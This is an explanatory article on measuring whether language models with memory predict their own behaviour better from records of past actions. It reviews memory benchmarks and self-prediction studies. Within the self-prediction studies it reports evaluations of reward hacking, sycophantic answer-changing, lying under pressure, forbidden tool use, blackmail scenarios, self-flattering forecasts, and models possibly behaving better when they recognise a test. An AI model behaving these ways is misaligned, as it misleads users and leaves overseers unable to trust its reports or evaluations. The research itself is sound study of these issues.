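# How to tell whether a language model with memory has learned about itself from experience

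## What is self-knowledge from experience?

Self-knowledge from experience is a language model's ability to predict its own behavior better because it has a record of what it did before. A coding assistant has this kind of knowledge if it expects a tool to fail half the time because its notes list ten failures in twenty attempts. Another assistant might make the same forecast because its training data described the tool as unreliable, but it would not have learned this from experience. A researcher can't tell these cases apart from the forecast alone, and has to change the record, keep everything else the same, and see whether the forecast changes.

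### Where a language model keeps what it knows

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a small piece of text. Its predictions depend on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed once people start using the model. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, calls the knowledge in the weights "parametric memory" and explains that it emerged as a side effect of learning to predict text.

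A model can also use the text in its context window, which is everything it can refer to while it writes a response, including the response so far. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to working memory and gives a limit of one million tokens for the company's current models, about the length of three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

The model itself keeps nothing between sessions. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Using the Messages API*, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the programmer normally resends the whole conversation with every new message. The programmer can also write the assistant's side, so the earlier turns need not come from Claude. A line such as "I tried this yesterday and it failed" therefore doesn't guarantee that the model tried anything. This is awkward for users, but it lets experimenters give a model any past they like.

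*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a debugging assistant that works on one codebase for a week of sessions. Without memory, it relearns the directory layout every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. Developers therefore add a memory system that records what happened, merges or deletes some entries, and retrieves the relevant ones later. Du points out that the agent's actions determine what goes into memory and the memory shapes its next actions, so one bad entry can do damage for a long time.

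Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, sort such systems by where the memory sits:

- Retrieved text. The system stores notes, logs or summaries outside the model and copies some of them into the context window when they seem relevant. This is the most common form, and people can read and edit it. Anthropic uses it in its coding agent, Claude Code, where each session starts with a fresh context window and then loads notes that Claude wrote in earlier sessions.
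- Updated weights. Developers train the model further on its past episodes. Changing the original weights is expensive and can erase older knowledge. Some developers put the new memory in an adapter instead, a small set of extra weights that they can attach to the model or take off again.
- Latent states. The system saves numbers that the model computed while it processed earlier material, and feeds them back in later. These can preserve fine detail, but nobody can read them as text, which rules out some of the simplest tests.

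Some of what such a memory holds is about the user, such as a note that the user prefers metric units, and not about the model. From here on, "experience record" means stored traces of the model's own past actions and their outcomes, in any of the three forms.

### Where a correct self-prediction can come from

A self-prediction is a model's forecast of its own future behavior or success. The model makes the forecast in one run (the predictor) and does the task in a separate run (the actor), and researchers score the forecast against what the actor does. The forecast may be of a single answer or of a rate, such as how often the model gives up a correct answer when a user pushes back.

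Self-knowledge here means accuracy on this kind of test. It doesn't imply consciousness, since even a spreadsheet can forecast a printer's paper jams from a count of past ones. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) similarly tests whether models can report their internal states and leaves aside whether AI systems have subjective experience. The paper also excludes from introspection anything a model could infer by reading its own earlier outputs. By that standard, most of what a model learns from a written record is not introspection, though it can still be accurate and useful.

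A correct self-prediction can come from the training prior, meaning what a model expects of itself because of its training, before it has any record of its own conduct. Lindsey's example is a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer-based language model because its developers trained it to. The prior can also produce correct predictions about behavior. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured twelve model configurations on nine behavioral tests and found that largely the same academic subjects are hard for different models. On the test of academic subjects, a model's scores correlated at 0.83 with the average scores of the other models. A model that expects to do badly where AI systems generally do badly will therefore look fairly self-aware, even if it knows nothing specific about itself.

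A model can also work out the answer on the spot. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models questions such as whether their next number in a given sequence would be odd or even. A model could answer by internally computing the number it would have written and checking whether it is even. They call this self-simulation and offer it as a hypothesis about the mechanism, which they did not set out to confirm. They barred the models from reasoning in writing before answering, on the hypothesis that basic introspective abilities do not depend on it. A model that reasons first may also do the whole task and report the result instead of forecasting it. For that reason, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, allowed no hidden reasoning when they asked models to forecast their success on short coding tasks.

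Self-simulation works better for single answers than for rates. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this is because the computation that produces an answer also contains that answer's properties, while no single computation contains a rate across many situations. A model can perhaps simulate its next number, but it cannot as easily simulate a month of varied jobs and count the failures. This is more an interpretation than a finding, but if it is right, a record should help most with rates.

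The experience record is the remaining source. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes XConf, a system that stores graded episodes. Each episode contains the task, the model's reflection on its solution, its stated confidence, the outcome, and a lesson the model wrote after the grade arrived. In one illustrative episode, an agent orders groceries and books a delivery slot. Every call to the store's software returns a success code and the agent states a confidence of 0.90, but the job fails because the agent left out the slot and the delivery date defaulted to today. On a new task, XConf finds the 50 most similar episodes in which the model stated a similar confidence and computes how often the model succeeded. If a model states 0.9 confidence on tasks it gets right six times in ten, the lookup returns 0.6. The system then shows the model these episodes,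 has it state a revised confidence, and averages that confidence with the lookup result.

The same true statement can come from different sources. Binder and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly reports being bad at three-digit multiplication. If its training included a lot of negative feedback on such problems, another model could have drawn the same conclusion from that feedback. Without such feedback, the report might reflect something the model found in some other way.

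Self-knowledge from experience is the accuracy in a model's predictions about itself that comes from its record of experience, and that would disappear or change if the record were different. The definition depends on what causes the accuracy, not on whether the model mentions its past or sounds as if it remembers it.

### A worked example

Suppose a coding agent expects to succeed with a certain tool 80% of the time. In its current codebase, its true success rate is 50%, perhaps because the code is old and the tool assumes a newer layout. Before the agent has any record of its results there, its forecast is off by 30 percentage points.

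How far should twenty attempts move it? That depends on how firmly it holds the original expectation. Statisticians often describe a belief about a success rate with a beta distribution, which has two parameters that act like counts of successes and failures already seen. Let the agent's training prior be Beta(8, 2), as if it had watched ten attempts and seen eight succeed. The expected rate is 8/10 = 0.80. To update, one adds the new successes to the first number and the new failures to the second. After 20 attempts with 10 successes the belief is Beta(18, 12), and the new forecast is

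(8 + 10) / (10 + 20) = 18/30 = 0.60.

The error has fallen from 0.30 to 0.10. The forecast is a weighted average, one third prior (0.80) and two thirds record (0.50), and the weight on the prior shrinks as the record grows. If exactly half of the attempts succeed, the error after n attempts is 3/(10 + n):

| Attempts in the record | Successes | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
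| 10 | 5 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 90 | 45 | 0.53 | 0.03 |

The whole gain comes from the record, because the weights, the question and the prior are the same before and after. Without the twenty entries, the formula returns 0.80 again. The forecast also depends on chance, since twenty attempts at a true rate of 50% will not always give ten successes. Seven successes would have put the forecast at 0.50, and thirteen at 0.70.

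Developers use this arithmetic in real agents. *Darwinian Memory* (2026) describes a memory system for agents that operate graphical interfaces. The system estimates how often a stored plan fails in this way, using the overall failure rate as the prior. With the numbers above, its estimate would be 12/30 = 0.40. It then subtracts one standard deviation, about 0.09 here, to be more lenient toward plans with a short history.

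The example simplifies in two ways. First, the prior's weight of ten observations was chosen for illustration. Training doesn't assign such a weight to a model's expectations, and a researcher could only infer one from how far the model's forecasts move. Second, the example holds the true rate at 50%, while a real agent that reads about its ten failures might start using the tool differently, which would change the rate it is trying to predict. Models also don't reliably make this calculation when they read their own results. Barkan and colleagues gave models a series of coding tasks with a 50% chance of success, and all the models stayed overconfident, though some became less so.

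### The source claim and the access claim

When a model predicts its own behavior better with memory than without it, people tend to conflate two claims. The source claim is that the improvement came from the record in the model's memory. The access claim is that the model gains more from this record than an outsider would from reading it. The access claim requires privileged access, meaning information about itself that a model can use but an equally informed outsider cannot.

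In the tool example, the source claim is true but the access claim is false, because anyone who starts from Beta(8, 2) and reads the same twenty entries also arrives at 0.60. An outsider can even do better by starting from the same 80% but holding that view half as firmly. The prior is then Beta(4, 1), and the estimate is 14/25 = 0.56. This outsider does better by giving the original guess less weight, without knowing anything more about the agent than the agent does.

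Blandfort and Pawar observed something similar in real models. When the models forecast their own rates from only a description of the situation, their forecasts correlated at only +0.04 with what they then did. The correlation rose to +0.19 when each model was also shown its own measured rates on other parts of the same test. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached +0.28 from the same histories, which counts against the access claim, at least for these models and tests. The rise gives some support to the source claim but doesn't establish it, because a history also shows what kind of test this is and what typical rates look like, and that could help even if the particular outcomes did not matter. Zhang and colleagues checked this more directly by keeping the stored episodes but shuffling the outcomes among them, and the estimate was no longer useful.

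The access claim could still hold in other cases. A model might combine a record with a simulation of itself on the current task, which an outsider could not copy without the model's weights. The evidence on privileged access in general is mixed. Binder and colleagues found that models predict their own behavior better than other models trained on the same examples do, but *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behavior help predict that behavior more than other models' explanations do. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) states the standard for such tests, that the model should outperform another model with the same external information.

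A memory system can also make private information public. In XConf, the model's stated confidence is the most valuable part of the lookup, and it may well reflect something that only the model could have produced at the time. But once the system has stored it next to the outcome, an outsider can read it too. The better a record captures what the model noticed about its own work, the less advantage the model can have over an outsider who reads that record.

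The source claim may be all that matters to a developer who wants to know how often an agent will fail. If the record contains the information and the agent has no special way of reading it, a separate program can count the failures, and the developer can check the count. The agent can still report the result in the first person. Blandfort and Pawar note that a system that looks up its own behavioral record could describe itself accurately without any introspective mechanism. The access claim matters when the developer has to decide whether asking the agent adds anything to reading its logs.

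## What do existing memory and self-awareness benchmarks test?

Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A test of self-knowledge from experience would need to combine features of memory and self-awareness benchmarks. A model has past experience to draw on in memory benchmarks but doesn't forecast its own behavior. Self-awareness benchmarks do have the model judge its own abilities, though often without past experience to learn from.

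### Remembering a conversation

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses 500 questions to test whether a chat assistant remembers earlier conversations with a user. The researchers started with 164 user attributes, such as occupation and travel habits. For each attribute, a language model wrote a long paragraph about an imaginary user and proposed questions about it. Human experts discarded or rewrote most of these questions and kept about 5%. The researchers then broke each answer down into the facts needed to reach it, and had Llama 3 70B play both user and assistant in a chat where the user reveals one of those facts indirectly. For example, the user might ask for help with car insurance instead of saying they bought a new car. The researchers hid these chats among unrelated ones. The shorter version has a history of about 115,000 tokens per question, and the longer one has 500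 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens.

There are seven question types. Some require the system to recall a single fact that the user or the assistant mentioned, and others require it to apply a user's preference, combine information from several sessions, notice that a fact has changed, or reason about dates. In the seventh type, the history doesn't contain the answer, and the system should say so. GPT-4o compares each response with the reference answer and marks it right or wrong. Its marks agreed with those of human experts more than 97% of the time.

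One sample item in the conference version by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tests memory of a fact about the user. The question is "How long is my commute to work?" and the answer is 45 minutes each way, which the user mentioned while talking about audiobooks.

*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCoMo, which is even further from testing self-knowledge because the model under test takes no part in the conversation. Two language-model agents, each with a persona and a timeline of life events, chat over as many as 35 sessions, and human annotators correct the result. Conversations in the first version averaged 300 turns and 9,000 tokens. *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (October 2026) gives 600 turns and 16,000 tokens.

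The documentation for EvalScope's software version of *LoCoMo* includes the question "When did Caroline go to the LGBTQ support group?" The answer is 7 May 2023, which the model has to work out from the date of the first conversation, 8 May. EvalScope scores most answers by how many words they share with the reference answer. For trick questions, which the conversation doesn't answer, it checks whether the model declines.

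LongMemEval contains some questions about the assistant. In one, the user asks for the name of a romantic restaurant in Rome that the assistant recommended, and the answer is Roscioli. Llama 3 70B wrote the assistant's side of these chats, so "you" in the question usually refers to a model other than the one being tested. When Wu and colleagues tested two commercial products, ChatGPT and Coze, in August 2024, they left these questions out because neither product remembered anything the assistant had said. Leaving out the assistant's statements is sensible for personalization, but it means the system has no experience record.

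Both benchmarks date from 2024 and have become much easier since. In the original tests, GPT-4o answered 87% of the LongMemEval questions correctly when it saw only the relevant chats, and 61% when it had to read the shorter, 115,000-token version of the full history. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes memory systems as scoring near the maximum on both benchmarks. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) points out that the 115,000-token history now fits in a context window, so a system can do well without storing anything.

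LoCoMo scores are hard to interpret even as a measure of memory. Penfield Labs found 99 errors in the answers to 1,540 questions, so a system that got everything right would score only about 93.6% with a strict judge. But the language model that marked the answers accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong ones. The full test has 1,986 questions. Unfortunately, recent papers such as *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) drop the trick questions and use only the remaining 1,540. The trick questions are probably the closest LoCoMo comes to testing self-knowledge, because they require a system to notice that it has no record of something.

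A perfect score on both benchmarks would show that a system can find details like the commute and the support group in a long history. But it wouldn't tell a developer how often the system gives up a correct answer when a user pushes back, because no item depends on what the system itself does.

### Recalling oneself and predicting oneself

A benchmark could use real logs of the model's own conversations and add questions such as "what did you answer last week?" This would test whether the model can recall what it did, but not whether it can predict what it will do. The answer to a prediction question doesn't exist until the actor has done the task, whereas the answer to a recall question is already in the log. A researcher can therefore write the answer key for recall questions before running the model, and anyone who reads the log carefully can get full marks.

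For example, say a coding agent's log covers 20 bug fixes. The agent failed on 2 of 16 bugs in Python and 3 of 4 in Rust, another programming language. When a user asks how many fixes failed, it correctly answers five. The next week it gets ten more bugs, all in Rust. If it forecasts a 25% failure rate because it failed on 5 of 20, it will probably be far off, even though it has forgotten nothing. The Rust entries suggest a rate closer to 75%, but four attempts are very few, so a good forecast also depends on what the agent expected before it had any record. To make that forecast, the agent has to decide which entries are relevant, how much they should count, and whether anything has changed since, none of which is needed to answer a recall question.

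An agent might also forecast its own performance fairly well from the single line "Rust: 1 of 4 succeeded", without being able to name any bug it worked on. If developers train the experience into the weights, there may be no separate episodes to recall. Perfect recall is therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for self-prediction. Recall questions are still useful because, when a forecast fails, they can show whether the agent had lost the record or used it badly.

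*LongMemEval-V2* (2026) uses the stored runs of web agents instead of chats, with histories of 25 to 115 million tokens and 451 questions. The memory system reads the runs one by one, then returns relevant material for each question. According to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), the questions cover changes on websites, workflows and recurring failure modes. The questions about recurring failures concern failures already in the stored runs. To turn them into tests of self-prediction, researchers would have to send the agent back to the same site and count how often it fails.

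### Learning from one's own actions

*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks where a system produces an answer, including LoCoMo and LongMemEval, from benchmarks where it has to act on what it remembers. MemoryArena (He et al.) is in the second group and has 701 tasks in shopping, group travel, web search, and formal reasoning in mathematics and physics. Each task has about seven linked subtasks in separate sessions and takes about 57 actions in total. In a shopping task, the agent may buy a television in one session and a stand in a later one. It has to remember which television it bought, because a 75-inch television fits on a 70-inch stand but not on a 50-inch one.

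Agents that do very well on LoCoMo do poorly here. *Harness the Memory* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solved 15% of the 40 mathematics tasks with the benchmark's own keyword-search memory. On travel planning, it scored between 2.6% and 4.0% with every memory design. These scores are too low to tell good designs from bad ones for an agent of this size.

The memory in MemoryArena is a true experience record, because the agent itself bought the television. But the agent only needs the television's size to choose a stand, and any other agent with the receipt would choose the same one. The agent doesn't have to estimate how likely it is to choose correctly.

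*S3Gym* (2026), from a team at ByteDance and two other organizations, comes closer. It consists of seven text-based games, including chess, Minesweeper and Tetris. The model first explores each game under permissive settings and then plays stricter versions that it hasn't seen. With each move, it states the immediate reward it expects. A program computes the true reward, which the model doesn't see during exploration. The model's experience from exploration carries over to the stricter versions as raw history in the context window, as a written summary, or through further training.

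None of the three methods worked best everywhere. Summaries helped when a few strategic rules captured most of the experience, while raw history was often better when success depended on exact details. Training greatly improved performance in some games and seriously harmed it in others.

Since S3Gym stores the model's expected rewards beside the true ones, researchers could check whether the gap between them narrows with experience. A narrower gap wouldn't establish self-knowledge, because the reward for a Tetris move depends on the board and the rules, not on who makes the move, so the model may simply have learned the game. A question such as "In how many of your next ten games will you make an illegal move?" would test self-prediction. The record the model reads also omits the true rewards, which it would most need to correct itself. It contains the model's own scores and the visible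 state of the game, so a model that overrates its moves will mostly read that they were good.

Other recent work measures whether experience improves performance. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes comparing an agent with accumulated memory to the same agent after a reset. According to S3Gym's paper, PAST-Bench similarly runs matched sequences of tasks with and without retained experience. This is the right kind of comparison for the source claim, but it would have to measure the accuracy of the agent's forecasts as well as its success. Forecasts can become less accurate as performance improves. For example, an agent that has improved a lot may underestimate itself if most of its record dates from when it was worse.

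*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, scores the outcomes of professional tasks and lets each system decide what to remember and how to use it, so it doesn't close the gap either.

### Judging one's limits without a record

*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) defines self-awareness as knowing when a task needs an outside tool, and acting accordingly. If a user asks for the capital of France and today's weather there, the agent should look up only the weather. The paper's dataset, KAware, has 1,076 tasks, of which 310 need tools throughout, 398 need none, and 368 are mixed. Each model faces a task in two settings. In the "knowing" setting, it can't carry out the task and only names the tools it considers necessary. In the "acting" setting, it works normally and the researchers record which tools it uses.

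This resembles a predictor and an actor, but Li and colleagues compare each of the model's two lists of tools with the correct list, never with each other. They divide the number of tools that appear in both the model's list and the correct one by the number that appear in either. They then take the harmonic mean of the two average scores, which is low if either one is low. A model that names an unnecessary search tool and then uses it scores zero on both lists, although it described its own behavior perfectly.

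The difference matters in practice. GPT-5 had the best average of the 18 models, at 69.73. Qwen3-max completed 95.98% of the tasks that need no tools but scored only 15.52 on them, against GPT-5's 72.22, because it kept naming and using tools anyway. On these tasks a model gets credit for naming no tool or using none, so the published averages allow a rough check of how well its statements matched its actions:

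| Tasks that need no tools | GPT-5 | Qwen3-max |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly named no tool | 94.22% | 13.32% |
| Correctly used no tool | 58.54% | 18.59% |
| Statement and action could agree on | at most 64% | at least 68% |

GPT-5 named a tool on 58.54% of the tasks and used one on 94.22%, so on at least 35.68% it named no tool and then used one. Its answers about whether a tool was needed could therefore match its tool use on at most 64% of the tasks. Qwen3-max named a tool on 86.68% and used one on 81.41%, so it must have done both on at least 68%. Although Qwen3-max had the far lower score, its answers apparently matched its own behavior more often on whether it would use any tool. However, the researchers asked which tools were necessary, not which ones the model would use.

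The answer key is also the same for every model. Li and colleagues count a tool as necessary if it provides something that language models in general lack, such as live data or access to private accounts. A model can therefore do well by knowing from training what language models can't do. The models do these tasks without examples or a record of earlier attempts, so a good score can't come from experience.

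"Awareness" can also mean something much broader. *AwarenessBench* (2026) assesses the cognitive capabilities of language models and cites work on topics ranging from pilots' situational awareness to whether models know what they don't know. A high awareness score is evidence of self-prediction only if the test compares a model's forecasts with what it later does.

### How the benchmarks compare

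To test the source claim, a benchmark would need a record of the model's own actions, a forecast that researchers score against its later behavior, and a comparison with a different record. None of the following six has all of these:

| Benchmark | Whose past is in memory? | Does a record accumulate? | Does the model predict itself? | Is another model's record a control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | Mostly the user's | Yes, but from ready-made chats | No | No |
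| LoCoMo | Two fictional speakers' | Yes, but from ready-made chats | No | No |
| *LongMemEval-V2* | Web agents', from stored runs | Yes, but from ready-made runs | No | No |
| MemoryArena | The agent's own | Yes | No | No |
| *S3Gym* | The model's own | Yes | Only the reward for its current move | No |
| KAware | Nobody's | No | No, it names the tools a task needs | No |

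## How well do models predict themselves without memory?

Without memory, language models are poor at predicting how often they will behave in a given way, and what they get right is mostly true of AI assistants in general. They are somewhat better at judging whether they can answer a particular question. An experiment on memory has to use these results as a baseline, because a model with a record of its past might make a good forecast that it would have made without the record.

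### Predicting rates of behavior

The broadest evidence comes from Blandfort and Pawar, who compared fifteen ways of predicting a model's behavior across nine evaluations. Three of the evaluations use questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic subjects. They measure how often a model answers correctly, gives up a correct answer when a user disagrees, and picks an answer it believes is wrong because that answer earns more points (reward hacking). The other six cover demographic bias, lying under pressure, use of forbidden tools, an airline agent breaking company policy, the same agent handing customers over to a human, and extreme scenarios in which a model could resort to blackmail. Blandfort and Pawar tested six small and mid-size models, plus three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) that were each run with and without reasoning, for a total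 of twelve entries.

Each evaluation measures the rate of a behavior in many kinds of situation, called conditions. In the sycophancy test, each condition is an academic subject, such as astronomy. The model answers 20 questions on the subject, a user insists on a different option, and the rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons. A forecasting method must predict this rate for each subject. The researchers chose each method's settings using some of the conditions, then scored the method once on the rest, which were 23 subjects in the sycophancy test.

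The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured rates. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The overall level doesn't matter. A model that predicts 10%, 20% and 30% for three subjects and then gives in 50%, 60% and 70% of the time gets a perfect score, although it is off by 40 percentage points every time. A model that predicts the same rate everywhere gets zero. These are the averages over models and evaluations:

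| What the forecast uses | Whom the question is about | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model itself | +0.04 |
| A description of the situation | AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The exact test items | The model itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, each about itself | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | (no question) | +0.53 |

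Direct questions did badly partly because models often denied everything. In the test with forbidden tools, every model predicted that it would never use them in any condition. When the researchers instead had models choose which of two situations was more likely to lead to the behavior, the correlation rose to +0.22. They also tried a survey technique in which a model reports only how many behaviors on a list it would engage in, without saying which. The correlation was zero on the four evaluations where they tried it, so hiding the truth is probably not the main problem.

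For the rows with exact items, the model saw each test question, including any pushback from the user, and made a forecast for that item alone. The researchers then averaged the forecasts for each condition, so the model didn't have to estimate a rate. It still reached only +0.24.

### Is the forecast about the model itself?

The generic-subject question uses the same items but replaces "you" with "capable AI agents in general". If models had information about themselves in particular, this change should have made their forecasts worse, but it didn't. Forecasts about the model itself scored 0.03 lower on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 lower to 0.03 higher.

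A model might, however, answer the question about AI in general by working out what it would do itself. Both forecasts would then contain information about the model, and equal scores wouldn't count against self-knowledge. But forecasts that contain such information should fit the model's own behavior better than other models' behavior. Blandfort and Pawar checked this for the forecasts about "you" and found a correlation of +0.27 with the model's own behavior and +0.25 with other models' behavior. The difference, which they call the self-advantage, is only +0.02.

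The +0.35 for other models' answers is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it appears, because it comes from averaging several forecasts, which cancels some of their individual errors. The average could beat a single forecast even if each model had slightly more information about itself than about the others. Comparing single forecasts avoids this problem. When six models forecast one another's exam results by name, all five others predicted Llama 3.3's results better (+0.29 to +0.50) than Llama 3.3 did (+0.07).

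The last row of the table is the cross-model mean, which forecasts a model's rate as the average measured rate of the other models. This forecast scores +0.53 without using any data from the model under test. A model with memory could therefore get close to +0.50 by learning what AI systems typically do on a test, without learning anything that sets it apart from them.

### How much is there to know?

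A low score can also mean that there was little to predict, and one reason is noise. If a model's true accuracy in astronomy is 50%, the rate measured on 20 questions has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 0.11, so a result of 40% or 60% would be unremarkable. Even a perfect forecast of the true rates would therefore not exactly match the measured ones. The noise ceiling, c, is the correlation between that perfect forecast and the measured rates.

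Blandfort and Pawar estimate c by simulating repeated measurements and checking how well they agree. The agreement gives the reliability, the share of the variation in measured rates that comes from real differences between subjects, and c is the square root of the reliability. If true rates have a standard deviation of 0.23 across subjects and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.11, the reliability is 0.23² / (0.23² + 0.11²) = 0.81, and c is 0.9. Blandfort and Pawar drop cases with a reliability below 0.5, where noise causes more than half of the variation.

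Another reason is that models resemble each other. Let r_pool be the correlation between a model's measured rates and the cross-model mean. The share of the model's reliable variation that is specific to it is then

1 − (r_pool / c)²

Dividing by c corrects for noise, and squaring turns a correlation into a share of variance. If r_pool is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the unexplained share is 1 − (0.6 / 0.9)² = 1 − 0.44 = 0.56. What other models do therefore explains less than half of what one could reliably predict about this model. Without the correction, the unexplained share would be 0.64, because the formula would count some of the noise as distinctive to the model.

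The share ranges across evaluations from about 0.04 for exam accuracy to about 0.97 for breaking airline policy. It is about 0.10 for reward hacking, 0.62 for forbidden tools and 0.76 for demographic bias.

A null result on exam accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks self-knowledge. With a share of 0.04 and a ceiling of 0.85, the cross-model mean already reaches a correlation of 0.83. Complete self-knowledge could raise that by only 0.02, which an experiment would almost certainly miss. In the worked example, it would raise the correlation from 0.6 to 0.9.

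A null result on airline policy should be much more informative, but that evaluation has only seven test conditions, so its correlation is very uncertain. Demographic bias is probably the best compromise, with a high share and 33 conditions. Forecasts from the exact items reached +0.26 there, whether the question was about the model or about AI in general. This is fairly good evidence against a large benefit from self-knowledge, at least for this behavior.

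The share is an upper limit on what a model could know about itself, because it may be unable to report some of its stable quirks. Blandfort and Pawar also warn against treating the cross-model mean as a score to beat, because a model can know itself well and still score lower. On reward hacking, a model that knew all its own quirks and nothing else would score about 0.3, compared with 0.89 for the cross-model mean.

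A better test is how much a forecast adds to the cross-model mean. A partial correlation measures this by removing what the mean already predicts and correlating the rest. Forecasts from exact items added +0.12 (interval +0.05 to +0.20), while forecasts from a description added +0.04, with an interval that includes zero. The +0.12 is the study's best evidence of self-knowledge, but it is weak. A model could also produce this result by noticing something about AI systems in general that the average of these particular models misses. A memory experiment could compute the same partial correlation with and without the experience record.

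### Flattery, model size and limits

Models' forecasts are mostly more flattering when the question is about themselves rather than AI in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, forecasts from a description were 0.15 lower for the model itself than for AI in general. For example, a model might forecast a rate of 40% for AI agents and 25% for itself. With the exact items, the gap was 0.09. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, models gave higher forecasts for themselves. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is less reliable than the planned comparisons.

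Forecasts that flatter the model can still be closer to the truth on average. On reward hacking, forecasts about the model itself were on average only 0.02 too low, while those about AI in general were 0.31 too high. A record in memory could correct the overall level of a model's forecasts without improving their correlation with its behavior. For example, a model that learns it gives in 30% of the time overall may switch from predicting 0% in every case to predicting 30% in every case, and its correlation score would be zero both times. Experiments should therefore report the size of the errors as well as the correlation.

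The frontier models did not predict themselves detectably better than the smaller models. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, their forecasts from a description scored 0.02 higher, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17. Because these scores are so low, a gain of 0.17 would be large, so the study doesn't rule out a substantial improvement. Across all twelve entries, models with higher exam scores tended to predict themselves better (a correlation of 0.48), but with so few entries this could easily be chance.

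Blandfort and Pawar list several other limits:

- The evaluations are public, so models may have met them in training. This should make self-prediction easier, and so it can't explain the weak results.
- The self-specific share depends on which models are in the comparison. A pool of closer relatives would probably make each model look less distinctive.
- A model may notice that it is in a test and behave better than usual. If it had correctly forecast its ordinary behavior, the researchers would count the forecast as wrong. Some frontier models never misbehaved in certain evaluations, which left no variation to predict, and the study can't tell whether they were well-behaved or had recognized the test.

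The behavior itself may also be hard to predict. The researchers had another model write new scenarios from the same descriptions, then ran the models on them. A model's behavior in the new scenarios correlated at only +0.14 with its behavior in the original test. If behavior depends this much on details, a record of last month's jobs may be less useful for predicting behavior in next month's jobs than one would hope.

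### Predicting single answers

Models seem to do better when they only have to judge one question at a time. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested this with two games in which a model acts on what it knows about itself without having to describe it.

In the delegate game, a model first sees how well a simulated teammate does on a set of questions. It then answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate, with the goal of getting as many right as possible between them. A model that can tell which questions it would get wrong should pass those to the teammate. Ackerman had already given the model all the questions separately, and so knew the right choices in advance.

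A model could also do well by passing on questions that look hard to anyone. Ackerman therefore controlled for features such as topic and length and, for some models, for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. After these controls, many of the 17 models still tended to pass on questions they had got wrong, but the partial correlation never exceeded 0.3. The partial correlation between passing and the model's uncertainty (how evenly it spread its probabilities over the answer options) reached nearly 0.5. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose well enough for the team to beat its better member, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the four question sets.

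In the second-chance game, the model sees a question from the earlier test and a message that its answer was wrong, which may or may not be true. It has to give a different answer without seeing its first one, so it must work out what it would have said and avoid it. A model with a record of its earlier answers could look them up instead, so the game tests self-prediction only in a model without memory.

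Models also change some answers just because the prompt is worded differently. Ackerman measured this with a neutral message that the response had been lost in transmission. If a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 50% after being told that it was wrong, its score is (0.50 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.375, where 1 is perfect. Many models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

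A model could raise its score without predicting itself, for instance by answering more randomly. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both question sets that none of the alternative strategies could explain. According to an interim report on these experiments, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, GPT-4o moved to its original second choice in 73% of the factual answers it changed, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the three remaining options. One would expect the higher rate from a model that could tell what its first choice had been.

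Smaller models may lack this ability, or may be unable to put it into numbers. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) asked ten small open models to estimate, before answering a factual question, how likely they were to get it right. The correlation between these estimates and the models' actual accuracy was 0.04. The researchers then trained each model on its own results and read the estimate from its internal states, which raised the correlation to 0.73. But on topics far from the training data, the estimate mostly tracked how consistently a model would give the same answer, so a model that reliably picks the same wrong option would look confident.

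*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested 18 models on nine kinds of question about their own behavior, such as whether a change to a prompt would change their answer. In one example, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so together they weigh 623 pounds. The researchers added a note giving Alex's recorded weight as 497 pounds, which is one pound too low. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine of ten attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten, and Claude Opus 4.7 in three. In separate runs, all three predicted that the note would make no difference, saying they would trust the calculation. The researchers scored each prediction against the model's most common answer, so only Claude's was correct. But all three made the same prediction for the same reason, which suggests they relied on a shared idea of what a sensible AI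 model would do.

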